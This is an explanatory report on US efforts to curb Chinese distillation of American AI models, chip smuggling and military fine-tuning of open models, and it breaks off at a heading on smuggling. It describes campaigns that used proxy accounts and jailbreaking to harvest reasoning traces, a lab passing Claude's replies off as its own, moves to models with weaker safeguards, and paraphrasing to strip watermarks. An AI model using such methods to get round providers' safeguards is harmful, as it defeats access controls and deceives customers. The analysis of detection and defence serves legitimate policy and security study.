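# Can the United States make China curb AI distillation, chip smuggling and the military fine-tuning of American models?

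## What is the United States asking China to stop, and what would enforcement mean?

In 2026 the United States pressed China over three ways in which Chinese organisations use American AI technology against the wishes of the companies that built it or the government that regulates it. Chinese developers train their own models on answers from American models. They obtain American chips that US law bars anyone from sending them without a licence. Researchers with ties to the Chinese armed forces, the People's Liberation Army (PLA), download models that American companies have published and adapt them for military work. Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met three times the same year, in Beijing in May, in Washington in September and in Shenzhen in November, and they expect to meet again at the Group of 20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

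A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models at a given time. The leading American companies mostly keep theirs on their own servers, so customers can send questions and read answers but cannot download the model. The developer of an open-weight model publishes its weights (the learned numbers that determine how the model behaves), so anyone can download, run and modify it. Fine-tuning is training an existing model further on a smaller set of examples to fit it to a task. Distillation is training one model, the student, on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model, the teacher.

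Fine-tuning a model requires its weights, while distilling one requires only its answers. A single project can involve both. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), which carries a Reuters investigation, describes one such project at Shanghai Jiao Tong University. Researchers there turned about 5,000 answers by OpenAI's o1 model into 10,750 bilingual training examples, then used them to fine-tune Qwen2.5-72B, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba. They did not alter OpenAI's model, whereas in the military cases the researchers alter the American model itself.

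### Where the three demands come from

Washington wants an end to the distillation of American models, the smuggling of American chips, and the military fine-tuning of models that American companies have released openly, according to The Next Web's April 2026 news article *White House accuses China of industrial-scale AI model distillation*. The article gives no source for this list. It is a journalist's fair summary of American complaints, but the official record behind each item differs a good deal.

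Of the three US complaints, the one about distillation has the best-documented origin. On 23 April 2026 Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, sent the heads of federal departments and agencies a memorandum, NSTM-4, which Asia Times quotes at length. Kratsios wrote that foreign entities, principally based in China, were running "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns" to distil American frontier models. He said they used tens of thousands of proxy accounts, which hide who is using them, and jailbreaking, meaning prompts that get a model to ignore its safeguards. He conceded that the resulting models do not fully match the originals, but objected that they appear comparable on selected benchmarks at a fraction of the cost, and that the copiers can strip out security protocols in the process.

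Digital Policy Alert's *White House Office of Science and Technology Policy issued memorandum* (2026) lists the memorandum's four commitments. The government would share information with American AI companies about the tactics and actors behind the campaigns, help those companies coordinate with one another, and work with them on best practices for detecting and countering the campaigns. Last, it would explore measures to hold foreign actors accountable. Only the last commitment would impose anything on anyone in China, and it commits the government only to exploring such measures. The Next Web noted that Kratsios had issued a policy statement, with no sanctions or new blacklist entries. He addressed it to American agencies, so strictly speaking it makes no demand of Beijing.

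According to MeriTalk, Kratsios called distillation a "vital part" of the competitive AI ecosystem and used the word "unacceptable" only for efforts to undermine American research and development. He kept to that distinction in July, when, as reported in Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026), the administration accused the Chinese company Moonshot of copying Anthropic's Fable model but defended legitimate distillation and open-weight models in general. So the United States is asking China to stop *unauthorised* distillation, meaning distillation that violates the teacher model's terms of use or access limits. OpenAI and Anthropic both restrict the use of their outputs to build competing models, but those restrictions are contract terms, and AsiaOne's account states that distillation is not illegal. Beijing can reply, with some justice, that Washington wants the Chinese state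 to enforce private American companies' contracts.

The chip demand rests on much firmer law, but the law is American. Export controls require a government licence to send listed goods, software or technology to certain places, users or uses. The United States has applied them to advanced AI chips bound for China since October 2022 and widened them a year later. According to The Next Web, in January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that writes and enforces these controls, stopped presuming that it would refuse licences for Nvidia's H200 chip and began to judge applications case by case. In April the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, said that no H200s had yet gone to Chinese companies because the buyers were having trouble getting approval from their own government. On 16 November Washington announced a further tightening of the controls.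 In asking Beijing to stop chip smuggling, the United States is in effect asking China to help enforce an embargo against itself. Smuggling certainly happens, but The Straits Times' *AI rivalry hangs over Trump-Xi talks* (2026) describes its scale as unknown.

Of the three practices, military fine-tuning appears least in the official record. The standard example is ChatBIT, which researchers from PLA-linked institutions made by fine-tuning Llama 13B, an open-weight model from Meta, on military data for intelligence work. Meta's terms prohibit military use, but as The Next Web pointed out, Meta has no technical means of enforcing them once the weights are public. Digital Policy Alert's summary of NSTM-4 doesn't mention military fine-tuning, and the main bill in Congress on model copying doesn't address it because its sponsors limited the bill to closed models. American officials have complained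 about open models before, but in connection with a commercial rival. According to Asia Times, Lutnick told senators in January 2025 that the Chinese company DeepSeek had built its models cheaply with Nvidia chips bought through third countries and with data from Meta's open platform.

ChinaTechNews.com's *Chinese military used OpenAI, Anthropic AI outputs to train their defence systems* (2026) reports that in July 2026 Reuters reviewed more than 80 Chinese papers and patents and found military researchers training domestic systems on the outputs of American models. Although the military is involved, this is distillation rather than fine-tuning. The remedies for distillation apply because OpenAI and Anthropic still control access to the models in question, whereas Meta cannot recall Llama.

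### What American officials have put to Beijing

On 24 April, the day after the memorandum, the State Department cabled its posts worldwide, telling them to warn foreign governments about Chinese distillation. According to the cable, as quoted in Dawn's *US State Department orders global warning about alleged AI theft by DeepSeek* (2026), a Reuters report, a separate "demarche request and message" had gone to Beijing for diplomats there to raise with the Chinese government. A demarche, as Lawfare explains, is a formal raising of concerns with another government. The cable shows that Washington told its diplomats to make one, but not whether they did.

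There is better evidence from July that the complaint reached China. Three people familiar with the discussions told Reuters that Commerce Department officials raised the collection of American models' outputs with Chinese regulators in Chengdu and warned that some of it could amount to intellectual property theft. The Chinese side defended distillation as a standard technique. It said it was open to acting in cases that did amount to such theft, but a US official said it made no concrete commitments.

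Reuters's accounts of both exchanges concern distillation. American officials may well have raised chip smuggling and military fine-tuning in private, but the public record shows a formal request only about distillation. The other two demands are inferred, the one on chips from American law and the one on military fine-tuning from American worry about open-weight models.

Beijing first publicly denied the accusations, then accused American companies of distillation. In April Foreign Ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun called the claims groundless and urged Washington to stop suppressing China's technological development, as O'Brien (2026) reported in *Trump administration vows crackdown on Chinese companies 'exploiting' AI models*. By July the Commerce Ministry was saying that many American companies had distilled Chinese models, a claim quoted in CNA's *Beijing says US firms train AI models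 on Chinese examples* (2026). If Chinese negotiators press that claim, any agreement on distillation would have to bind American developers too.

### Who acts for each government

Several US agencies share the work. The White House science office states the policy on distillation. The Commerce Department, through BIS, licenses chips and keeps the Entity List, which names foreign organisations that nobody may supply with controlled American items without a licence. Commerce officials also conducted the talks in Chengdu. The State Department carries formal messages. The Treasury runs blocking sanctions, which freeze a target's assets under US jurisdiction and bar Americans from dealing with it. The Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, has also been the public face of the wider AI dialogue with China. His description of it in ChinaTechNews.com's *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation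 and competition* (2026) is mostly about shared risks: testing models before release, keeping humans in command, and a channel for warning each other of serious incidents. The same departments can be conciliatory and punitive within a week. Bessent and the Secretary of State, Marco Rubio, sat beside Trump in Shenzhen days after their departments had helped draft the latest chip curbs, according to China Money Network's *Xi Courts Trump in China as Chip Fight Tests Ties* (2026).

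Bessent's counterpart in China is Vice-Premier He Lifeng. The Ministry of Commerce (MOFCOM) handles trade talks, China's own export controls and economic countermeasures, which it threatened again in November. The Foreign Ministry and the embassy in Washington issue the denials. The Cyberspace Administration regulates online services, including AI. Each president can overrule his own country's offices, and Trump has treated technology controls as something to trade.

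### Three meanings of "enforce"

People who ask whether the United States can "enforce" these demands may have any of three arrangements in mind.

One is restraint by agreement, in which Beijing promises to stop a practice and Chinese regulators police Chinese firms. This is the only arrangement that needs China's consent, and that consent might be narrow. In the Chengdu exchange, Chinese officials offered to act against intellectual-property theft, which leaves them to decide what counts as theft. To meet the military demand, Beijing would have to restrain its own armed forces.

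Enforcement could also mean punishment, where Washington finds a breach, identifies who did it and penalizes them. Washington threatened sanctions in July over alleged technology theft, according to The Straits Times' *China accuses US AI firms of using its data* (2026). The House Foreign Affairs Committee has also advanced a bill, the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act, that would create a public list of offenders and allow the president to sanction them. Punishment doesn't need Beijing's consent, but it does need attribution, meaning proof of who did it that is strong enough to justify a penalty. In September, the NSA, CISA and FBI took a step toward attribution. Their *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026) named six Chinese companies and judged that they had acted "likely with Chinese government awareness", which is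 a weaker charge than acting at the government's direction.

The last is denial, in which the American government or American companies make the practice impossible, or at least slow and expensive, whatever China thinks of it. Companies practise denial when they close suspicious accounts, as do OpenAI, Anthropic and Google when they share warnings about distillation campaigns through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. Trump's memorandum NSPM-11 of June 2026, covered in The Next Web's *Trump orders the military to adopt AI faster, protect models from China*, directs military and intelligence agencies to protect frontier models from foreign theft. For open-weight models, denial could only mean not publishing them, and the administration has endorsed publishing them.

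These arrangements can support each other. Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* (2026) argues that punishment could lead to agreement, because the House bill would permit sanctions without requiring them. A president could therefore withhold sanctions if Chinese laboratories ended their campaigns and made commitments that outsiders could verify. The article also argues that denial alone is unlikely to work, because Chinese laboratories gain a lot from distillation and lose very little when a company catches and blocks them, so private defences don't change their incentive.

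### A test for compliance

That reasoning has a simple general form, familiar from the economics of crime. A party complies when its gain from a breach is smaller than the chance of being caught times the penalty it expects someone to impose:

$$G < p \times E$$

Here $G$ is the gain, $p$ is the chance of being caught and $E$ is the expected penalty. $E$ equals the penalty on paper multiplied by the chance that the other side imposes it after catching the culprit, so it is usually smaller than the penalty on paper.

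In an example with invented numbers, a firm would save $100 million by distilling an American model, and the threatened penalty is $400 million.

| Chance of being caught | Chance the penalty follows | Expected cost of a breach | What the firm does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 100% | $200 million | Complies |
| 10% | 100% | $40 million | Breaches |
| 50% | 20% | $40 million | Breaches |
| 10% | 20% | $8 million | Breaches |

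The stated penalty is four times the gain in every row, but it deters the firm in only one. Poor detection and doubt that the threat will be carried out weaken deterrence equally, and their effects multiply. To deter the firm in the bottom row, Washington would have to threaten a penalty of more than $5 billion, which would probably be even harder to believe.

Both weak spots exist in the real dispute. Unauthorised distillation is hard to detect, and Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told O'Brien that picking it out from the mass of legitimate requests would be like "looking for needles in an enormous haystack". Chinese companies also have reason to doubt that the United States would impose sanctions. Chan thought Trump might not want to upset Xi before a summit, and there has been one on the calendar for most of the year. Sanctions would also hurt American firms that have built products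 on Chinese open-weight models, as Just Security's author concedes.

The test implicitly assumes that a party that complies will escape the penalty. Suppose the firm in the top row believes it has a 40% chance of being blacklisted even if it never distils anything. Breaching then raises its risk by only ten percentage points, from 40% to 50%, and the deterrent shrinks from $200 million to $40 million. Chinese officials describe American technology controls as containment that would continue whatever China did. To the extent they believe this, new penalties produce less compliance than their size suggests.

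Denial reduces the firm's saving, which is the other side of the inequality. If blocked accounts and patchy data cut that saving from $100 million to $30 million, the firm complies even in the $40 million rows, with no change in the penalty or in anyone's belief in it.

An agreement, by contrast, works only if both Beijing and Chinese firms have reason to comply. Beijing must judge that it is better off complying, given the chips, tariff relief or goodwill it would forfeit by cheating. Each Chinese firm must then judge that it is better off obeying Beijing, which depends on how closely Chinese regulators look for violations and what they do when they catch a national champion.

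## How does unauthorised distillation work, and can it be proved?

Distillation leaves traces in the records of the company whose model answered the questions and in the resulting student model. The chance of catching a distiller depends on what an investigator can learn from each.

### From a list of questions to a new model

A developer first looks for questions that the teacher answers well and its own model answers badly, in the skill it wants to improve, such as competition mathematics or repairing large programs. It sends these questions through the provider's API, the interface that lets software submit requests automatically, and stores the replies. The most useful replies include a reasoning trace, the step-by-step working that a model writes before its final answer. A student trained only on final answers learns much less about how to solve new problems.

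Then comes filtering. The developer throws out duplicates and wrong answers, checking mathematics against known solutions and code by running it. What survives is a file of questions paired with good answers, and the developer uses it for supervised fine-tuning, in which the student learns to reproduce the teacher's text. For a question $x$ and a teacher's answer made of tokens (words or pieces of words) $y_1, \dots, y_T$, training adjusts the student's weights $\theta$ to reduce this quantity:

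$$L(\theta) = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})$$

Here $p_\theta$ is the probability that the student gives to the teacher's actual next token. A token given a probability of 0.1 adds 2.3 to the total, and one given 0.9 adds only 0.1, so the total falls as the student gets better at predicting what the teacher would write. The formula doesn't use the teacher's weights, so keeping a model on a company's own servers doesn't prevent distillation.

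The Shanghai Jiao Tong University project of November 2024 followed this recipe. According to AsiaOne, the researchers translated their roughly 5,000 o1 answers with a second OpenAI model, GPT-4o mini, before training Qwen2.5-72B. They used 10,750 examples, a little over twice the number of answers, as one would expect if most answers were included once in each language. The project remains a clear example because the researchers published what they did, though all three models are now generations old and 5,000 answers is tiny compared with the campaigns that American companies alleged in 2026.

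*Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a paper from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, lists four other jobs the teacher can do: writing synthetic training data, supplying reasoning traces, cleaning the developer's existing data, and grading. Grading matters for reinforcement learning, where the student attempts a problem many times and training makes the higher-scoring attempts more likely. A short program can score a sum, but it takes a very capable judge to score the student's translation of a large codebase into another programming language, where every feature is meant to be preserved. A developer that uses an American model as the judge can benefit from its judgement without training on any text it wrote.

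### What carries over to the student

Distillation transfers selected skills from a leading model but not its full abilities, and developers still need advanced chips to train the student. A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that distillation appeals to developers short of computing power because they can reuse the result of one expensive query. *AI Distillation Attacks*, a memo from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), adds that a teacher's outputs can interact unpredictably with the student's earlier training and do not always improve the student. The memo also cautions that distillation may not help with reinforcement learning, though the grading method is an obvious way it could.

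Anthropic, which sells the Claude models, thinks distillation transfers a broad range of abilities. In experiments summarised in its September report, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), distilled models became more useful for dangerous biological and cyber work even when the harvested exchanges contained little on those subjects. Anthropic's explanation is that the models acquire general reasoning, which helps in every field. It also says that Claude's safeguards do not transfer. However, *Quantification of Large Language Model Distillation* (2025) suggests that one older model, Alibaba's Qwen-Max-0919, had absorbed a good deal of Claude's safety training. Both findings can be true, because a distilled model may learn to refuse requests from the text it trains on but cannot acquire the separate filters that a company runs around its model.

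Nobody has measured how much of China's progress comes from distillation. A US official told Reuters it was the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap, while two people familiar with Chinese developers' operations called it one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design. According to CNAS, settling the question would mean training the same Chinese model with and without the distilled data, which would cost hundreds of millions of dollars and require inputs no outsider has. Benchmark results don't help much either. Chinese models do relatively well on science and programming and worse on abstract puzzles, which would be expected from distillation but also from a company spending a limited budget on skills that customers pay for.

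CNAS nevertheless argues that distillation must be paying off, since well-run companies in a highly competitive market keep investing in it. That is decent evidence that the firms find it worth the money, but the sums are small by the standards of AI development, so the spending is weak evidence of how large the gain is. The paper's comparison of data volumes is even weaker. It cites an estimate by Nathan Lambert, a researcher at the Allen Institute for AI, that the 16 million exchanges Anthropic disclosed in February 2026 amounted to 150 to 400 billion tokens. It claims that even a third of this would exceed the fine-tuning data of DeepSeek's R1 model, about 6.4 billion tokens, "by orders of magnitude", but a third is between 8 and 21 times as much. DeepSeek's share of those exchanges was also under 1 per cent, or roughly 1.4 to 3.8 billion tokens, which is less than the R1 dataset.

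Distillation can also hurt the student's developer. The Shanghai researchers warned that relying on it too heavily could stifle original work and leave developers waiting for other people's breakthroughs. Michael Kratsios wrote in his April memorandum that the abilities of distilled models may not hold up as American companies get better at detecting distillation, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026).

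### What a provider can see

A company that serves its own model sees nearly everything about a request. CNAS sorts the evidence into the content of the prompts, the identity behind the account (including how it pays), the network the request comes from, and behaviour over time, such as volume and repeated templates.

A single request provides very little evidence of distillation. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) reproduces a typical prompt, which asks the model to act as an expert data analyst and give complete, transparent reasoning. Thousands of honest customers might write the same thing. Anthropic became suspicious because variations of the prompt arrived tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts, all aimed at the same narrow skill.

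A hypothetical example shows why providers look for patterns of this kind. Suppose a provider handles a billion requests, of which a million come from distillers. Its classifier (a program that sorts requests into suspect and innocent) catches 90 per cent of the distillers' requests and wrongly flags 0.1 per cent of everyone else's. It will flag 900,000 requests from distillers and 999,000 from other users. More than half of the flags are therefore wrong, so the provider has to combine evidence from many requests and accounts before it can be confident that any user is a distiller.

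Monitoring also has blind spots. Many customers reach American models through cloud companies such as Amazon, which promises not to share customers' prompts or the model's replies with the model's developer. A distiller that spreads its work over several providers shows each of them only a fragment. A laboratory can also buy transcripts of other people's conversations with a model, as Anthropic alleges SenseTime did, without holding a suspicious account at all. Helen Toner testified to the Senate Judiciary Committee in April that American companies' efforts to monitor and prevent misuse have had "mixed success" and that companies trade these efforts off against easy access for ordinary customers, though she thought the methods were improving (Toner, 2026).

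### The accusations of 2026

In February, Anthropic attributed over 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to three firms, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax. It explained its evidence in more detail than most such announcements do. It traced the DeepSeek accounts to particular researchers through request metadata, the technical information attached to each request. In Moonshot's case, the metadata matched the public profiles of senior staff. Anthropic detected MiniMax's campaign while it was still running and found that its timing matched the company's public product roadmap. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours. CNAS takes this as a sign of how quickly distillers adapt, but the roadmap match is stronger evidence, because many honest customers also switch on the day a better model comes out.

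In June Anthropic told two senators in a letter that operators linked to Alibaba's Qwen laboratory had used almost 25,000 accounts between 22 April and 5 June (eWeek, *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba of Extracting 28M Claude Responses*). By September it had raised its count for Alibaba to 151 million exchanges over a longer period, and said it had traced campaigns to seven Chinese laboratories since February. On 8 September the NSA, CISA and FBI issued an advisory naming six firms, a list that mostly matches Anthropic's. The advisory also listed the American models that each firm had targeted (Stan, 2026, *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*).

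| Firm | Anthropic, February | Anthropic, September | NSA, CISA and FBI, September |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 exchanges | Over 12.1 million in 14 days of July | Claude, Gemini, GPT and Grok, since late 2024 |
| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Over 23 million, May to July | Claude and GPT, from mid-2025 |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Named, no figure | Reasoning and reinforcement-learning data |
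| Alibaba | Not named | Over 151 million, May to July | Claude and GPT-5, late 2025 |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | Not named | Over 3.4 million in 17 days of June and July | GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus, by mid-2026 |
| Xiaomi | Not named | Over 400,000 in 20 days of March and April | Not named |
| SenseTime | Not named | Named, no figure | Not named |
| StepFun | Not named | Not named | Reasoning and coding, late 2025 to early 2026 |

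The counts are an unreliable measure of distillation, because an exchange with Claude is not necessarily a training example. Anthropic alleges that Moonshot forwarded almost 300,000 of its own customers' requests to Claude in ten days, passed off the replies as the work of its Kimi model, and saved at least some of them for training. If so, Moonshot deceived its customers, but only the saved replies count as distillation. Alibaba's engineers also used Claude to help build their internal training systems. Zhipu used most of its exchanges to clean up reasoning it had already collected.

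In July the White House accused Moonshot of distilling Fable, Anthropic's strongest generally available model, to build Kimi K3. The public evidence for this is thin. Anthropic's September report describes the campaigns it detected as aimed at Opus, a different line of Claude models, and mentions Fable in only one distillation case, apparently Zhipu's. According to Anthropic, Zhipu tried to extract Fable's cyber skills but gave up when the model's safeguards degraded the results. The White House may have had evidence that Anthropic left out. Based on what Anthropic has published, Moonshot distilled Claude on a large scale, but it is unclear whether it distilled Fable.

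The agencies' advisory covers models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI, according to CyberInsider, and refers to billions of tokens and millions of requests. The agencies called distillation "the core, not merely a supplement" of how the six firms develop models, and objected that DeepSeek's reported training cost of $5.6 million leaves out what it spent on acquiring distilled data. If the agencies relied mainly on logs from the American companies, however, the advisory gives the companies' case more authority without independently confirming it. The judgement that Beijing was likely aware would need other evidence, since an American company's logs can hardly show what officials in Beijing knew.

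Reuters' review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures, recruitment notices and government documents, which AsiaOne carried in November, is the only evidence that doesn't depend on an accuser, because it draws on Chinese researchers' descriptions of their own work. Alibaba staff wrote in April 2025 that they had used GPT-4 and GPT-4o to generate training material in languages other than Chinese for smaller Qwen models. A February 2026 paper by researchers from Shanghai Jiao Tong University and the delivery company Meituan described using GPT-4o to write plans for coordinating teams of AI agents, then using those plans to help train a smaller model to coordinate them. Government documents encourage distillation in general but do not instruct anyone to distil American models. The review proves that the practice is ordinary in China. But researchers who publish their methods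 presumably don't think they have much to hide, and the review doesn't prove the fraud that makes the American allegations serious.

### Evidence in the finished model

The crudest test is to ask a model what it is. *Quantification of Large Language Model Distillation* used prompts designed to get past a model's instructions and looked for answers that identified the model as another company's product. This test can understate distillation or suggest it where none occurred. Microsoft's Phi-4, which its developers openly trained on GPT outputs, did not get the highest score. A model may also name another company because it is making things up, or because the web pages it was trained on contain many answers from other chatbots. In May 2026, Claude Opus 4.8 sometimes answered that it was Qwen when users asked in Chinese what model it was. Gjorgjievski (2026), in *Did Claude Opus 4.8 distill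 Alibaba's Qwen?*, considered distillation an unlikely explanation. Accepting this sort of evidence against Moonshot would mean accepting it against Anthropic too.

Writing style gives a better signal. In *Frontier models need only one text*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) had 34 models from 11 laboratories write stories, news articles and opinion pieces, then asked five leading models to name the author of each text. The best three named the right company for about 98 per cent or more of the texts from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. They also attributed at least 89 per cent of the texts by Moonshot's Kimi K3 and Zhipu's GLM-5.3 to Claude. One of the three, Claude Fable 5.2, correctly named Moonshot for 93 per cent of the texts by Kimi K2.5 and 77 per cent of those by K2.6, the two versions before K3. So Kimi's prose became more like Claude's.

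A detector that doesn't recognise a new model may attribute its text to a famous one. Two of the detectors attributed 88 and 93 per cent of the older Kimi K2's texts to Claude as well. Desai and colleagues therefore examined the detectors' stated reasons, and found many more of Claude's particular habits in K3's texts than in K2's, including a dry wit and dashes with spaces around them. A separate statistical analysis of style found the same shift. This is good evidence that text from Claude somehow reached K3's training. It can't confirm or refute the White House's claim about Fable, because the detectors are very bad at identifying exact versions. One of them, Fable 5.2, named the exact model correctly for only one of 1,792 texts by models released in 2026.

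An AI agent's preferences among optional tools are somewhat distinctive, so they can also be used to compare models. *When Agents Look the Same* (2026) scored how similar these preferences were for different pairs of models. On tasks that both models solved, Kimi K2 and Claude scored 0.661, against 0.196 for GPT-5 and Claude. But on tasks that both models failed, Kimi was slightly closer to GPT-5 (0.387) than to Claude (0.355). If Kimi had simply inherited Claude's habits, one would expect the similarity to appear in failures too.

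*A Preliminary Study of LLM Distillation Inference* (Chen and Du, 2026) turns resemblance between models into a test with a known error rate. Chen and Du trained two sets of comparison models, one on the teacher's reasoning traces and the other only on reference answers, and measured how well each predicted the teacher's reasoning. Comparing a suspect model's score with both sets gives a p-value, which is the probability that a model trained independently would score at least as high. With the threshold at 2 per cent, the test caught every distilled model. But the teacher had only 7 billion parameters and the suspects 3 billion. Chen and Du could also train comparison models that closely resembled the suspects, whereas nobody outside Moonshot can train a similarly close, undistilled version of Kimi K3.

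Fingerprinting is a narrower test of whether two services are running the same model. *One Token Is Enough* (2026) compares how often each service gives particular one-token replies. When the test is set so that the rates of false matches and missed matches are equal, both are 7.3 per cent. It might catch a company serving Claude under another name, as Anthropic says Moonshot and DeepSeek did, but only if someone ran the test while the company was forwarding requests to Claude. The test is poor at identifying which model another was built from. One Nvidia model that openly derives from Meta's Llama came out closer to Qwen models than to any Llama, because heavy later training had overwritten the signal.

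### Watermarks that survive training

The most promising evidence is the kind a provider plants in advance, such as a text watermark. The watermark uses a secret key to favour some tokens over others in a way readers don't notice. A student model trained on enough of this text picks up the same slight preference, and researchers call a watermark that passes to the student in this way "radioactive". *TextSeal* (2026) marked a teacher model's reasoning traces with three schemes, including SynthID, and trained students on them. It detected all three marks in the students, far beyond the usual threshold for statistical significance.

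A very small bias is enough. In a simplified scheme, the key favours half of all tokens at each step, so an untouched model picks a favoured token half the time. If a suspect does so in $k$ out of $n$ cases, the strength of the evidence is

$$z = \frac{k - n/2}{\sqrt{n/4}}$$

If a suspect model picks favoured tokens 51 per cent of the time over 100,000 tokens, $k$ is 51,000 and $z$ is about 6.3. If the choices are independent, chance would produce a result this high less than once in a billion trials. This is much closer to proof than a resemblance in style, because a bias that depends on a secret key should have no innocent explanation.

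*Asking Back* (Yang, Ghasemian and colleagues, 2026) notes that paraphrasing the harvested answers before training can strip a token watermark while keeping the knowledge. The paper instead tests marking the teacher's behaviour, for instance with a habit in how it interacts with users, on 63 students trained on a marked teacher. Students built on Google's Gemma kept 88.9 per cent of the behaviour and those built on OLMo 80.9 per cent, but those built on Alibaba's Qwen kept only 45.2 per cent. The low figure for Qwen is a problem because the main suspects are Chinese companies. *Radioactive Feedback* (2026) covers the case where the teacher only grades. A mark hidden in the grades still reached the student and survived further training, though deliberate removal weakened it.

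A watermark appears only in text that a model produces after its provider turns the watermark on, so it can't settle disputes about student models trained on earlier text. Anthropic published an explanation of Claude's text watermark in August 2026, but it based its September accusations on traffic, not on a watermark test of a Chinese model.

### Why an accusation is easier than proof

A provider's logs may well be enough to convince it that a group of accounts belongs to the laboratory it accuses and is collecting training data. To prove this to outsiders, the provider would have to publish the logs, which contain customers' private data, partners' information and the signals it uses to recognise distillers. Distillers would then avoid those signals in their next campaign. Providers therefore publish totals and conclusions instead, and readers have to trust a company that competes with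 the accused laboratory and, in Anthropic's case, openly supports tighter controls on chips for China.

By contrast, anyone can repeat tests on the finished model, but these tests don't show who did what. Even if a watermark test proved that Claude's text had shaped Kimi K3, Moonshot might have harvested the text through fraudulent accounts, bought it from a data vendor, collected it from public web pages, or trained on another Chinese model that had distilled Claude first. Only some of these would breach Anthropic's terms, and current US export controls cover none of them, as Osmonbekov (2026) reported in June.

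The strongest case would combine logs that tie a laboratory to particular marked answers with a test that finds the same mark in the laboratory's next model. No one has published such a case. The public evidence that unauthorised distillation took place is still fairly persuasive. Logs, style and tool habits all point to distillation by Moonshot, and several American companies and three federal agencies accuse overlapping sets of firms. It is reasonable to believe that most of the named laboratories distilled American models without permission, but it is much less clear how much they gained and which model any one of them copied.

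How much this matters depends on who has to be convinced. The US government can examine private logs and punish a firm without publishing the evidence. Beijing has offered to act only against conduct that amounts to intellectual-property theft. A Chinese regulator willing to act would need evidence to show the accused company, and American providers have good reasons not to hand it over.

### How the companies defend themselves

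The simplest defence is to hide the reasoning. OpenAI has hidden its models' reasoning traces from users by default since before DeepSeek released R1, and fear of distillation is probably why Google began hiding Gemini's too, according to Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*. Anthropic now shows a summary of Claude's reasoning, which is less useful for training a student model than the original. With Fable 5.1, it also restricted how new API customers can alter the earlier parts of a conversation that contains encrypted reasoning. These measures make distillation harder but can't end it, because customers must still receive answers, which can be used as training data.

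Anthropic also runs classifiers meant to detect extraction and asks suspicious users to prove their identity. Before banning a network of accounts, it tries to trace the whole network to one organisation, because a distiller can replace accounts closed one at a time. OpenAI has published less about the protections it added in 2026. CNAS reports that OpenAI saw distillers change their methods in response and described the distillers as a "maturing ecosystem".

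In October, Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) reported early evidence that the company's new methods had cut the data distillers harvest by around 90 to 99 per cent. Reuters' *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026) gives the result as 10 to 100 times fewer reasoning tokens. The estimate can include only the extraction that Anthropic recognises. In a campaign the size of Alibaba's, a 90 per cent cut would leave 15 million exchanges, more than MiniMax collected in the campaign that caused alarm in February, while a 99 per cent cut would leave 1.5 million. The difference may matter a great deal, because Anthropic's own experiments showed large gains from fewer exchanges than the campaigns had harvested.

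The classifiers wrongly flag fewer than 0.1 per cent of cases, but Radar Digital's *Anthropic reduces extraction of Claude's reasoning by up to 100 times* (2026) notes that customers may still have to pay for legitimate requests the classifiers block.

Researchers are also trying to make a model's answers less useful for training other models. In *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting* (2026), a second model rewrites the reasoning so that it keeps its meaning for a reader but misleads a "student" model trained on it. This cut students' accuracy by up to 61.3 per cent, and stronger students lost more. But a distiller who can recognise altered traces can filter them out, or ask again until it gets unaltered ones. Hartman and Choraria (2026), in *Hiding in Plain Sight*, therefore altered only the few sentences that most influence the final answer,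 to make the changes harder to spot. Their students had at most 3 billion parameters, and it is unclear how well the method would work against a large laboratory that checks its data carefully.

Defending one model can also push distillers towards another. When Zhipu gave up on Fable, Anthropic saw Zhipu's employees switch to the older Claude Opus 4.6 and to another American company's leading model, because they judged the safeguards there to be weaker.

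## How do restricted American chips reach Chinese developers?

Developers that distil still need powerful chips for training. The best are Nvidia's, and US law bars anyone from selling the company's Blackwell chips, including the B200, B300 and GB300, to Chinese companies without a licence. The controls also cover the older A100, H100 and H200. Chinese developers gain access to these chips in three ways. Smugglers bring them into China with false papers. Subsidiaries and shell companies buy them outside China by posing as ordinary foreign customers. Developers also rent time on chips in data centres abroad, known as remote access, so no hardware has to enter China.

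Smuggling was illegal under American law throughout. Purchases by subsidiaries were mostly illegal too, because since late 2023 the licence requirement has applied to buyers in any country if their headquarters are in China. Even so, *Moonshot used banned Nvidia chips for Kimi K3* (2026) reports that Trump officials were examining whether sellers had used a loophole to supply Chinese subsidiaries abroad, and that a memorandum in May had reaffirmed the ban on selling Blackwell chips to Chinese companies. Remote access was lawful until 19 November 2026, when a Commerce Department rule began requiring licences for large amounts of it. Less than two weeks earlier, *Moonshot AI reportedly seeking access to Nvidia GPUs through European neoclouds* (Hess, 2026) described renting chips as a loophole in American law.

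Some Nvidia chips also reach China legally, including weaker ones that fall just below the export limits and any H200s that BIS licenses.

### One smuggling case, from order to delivery

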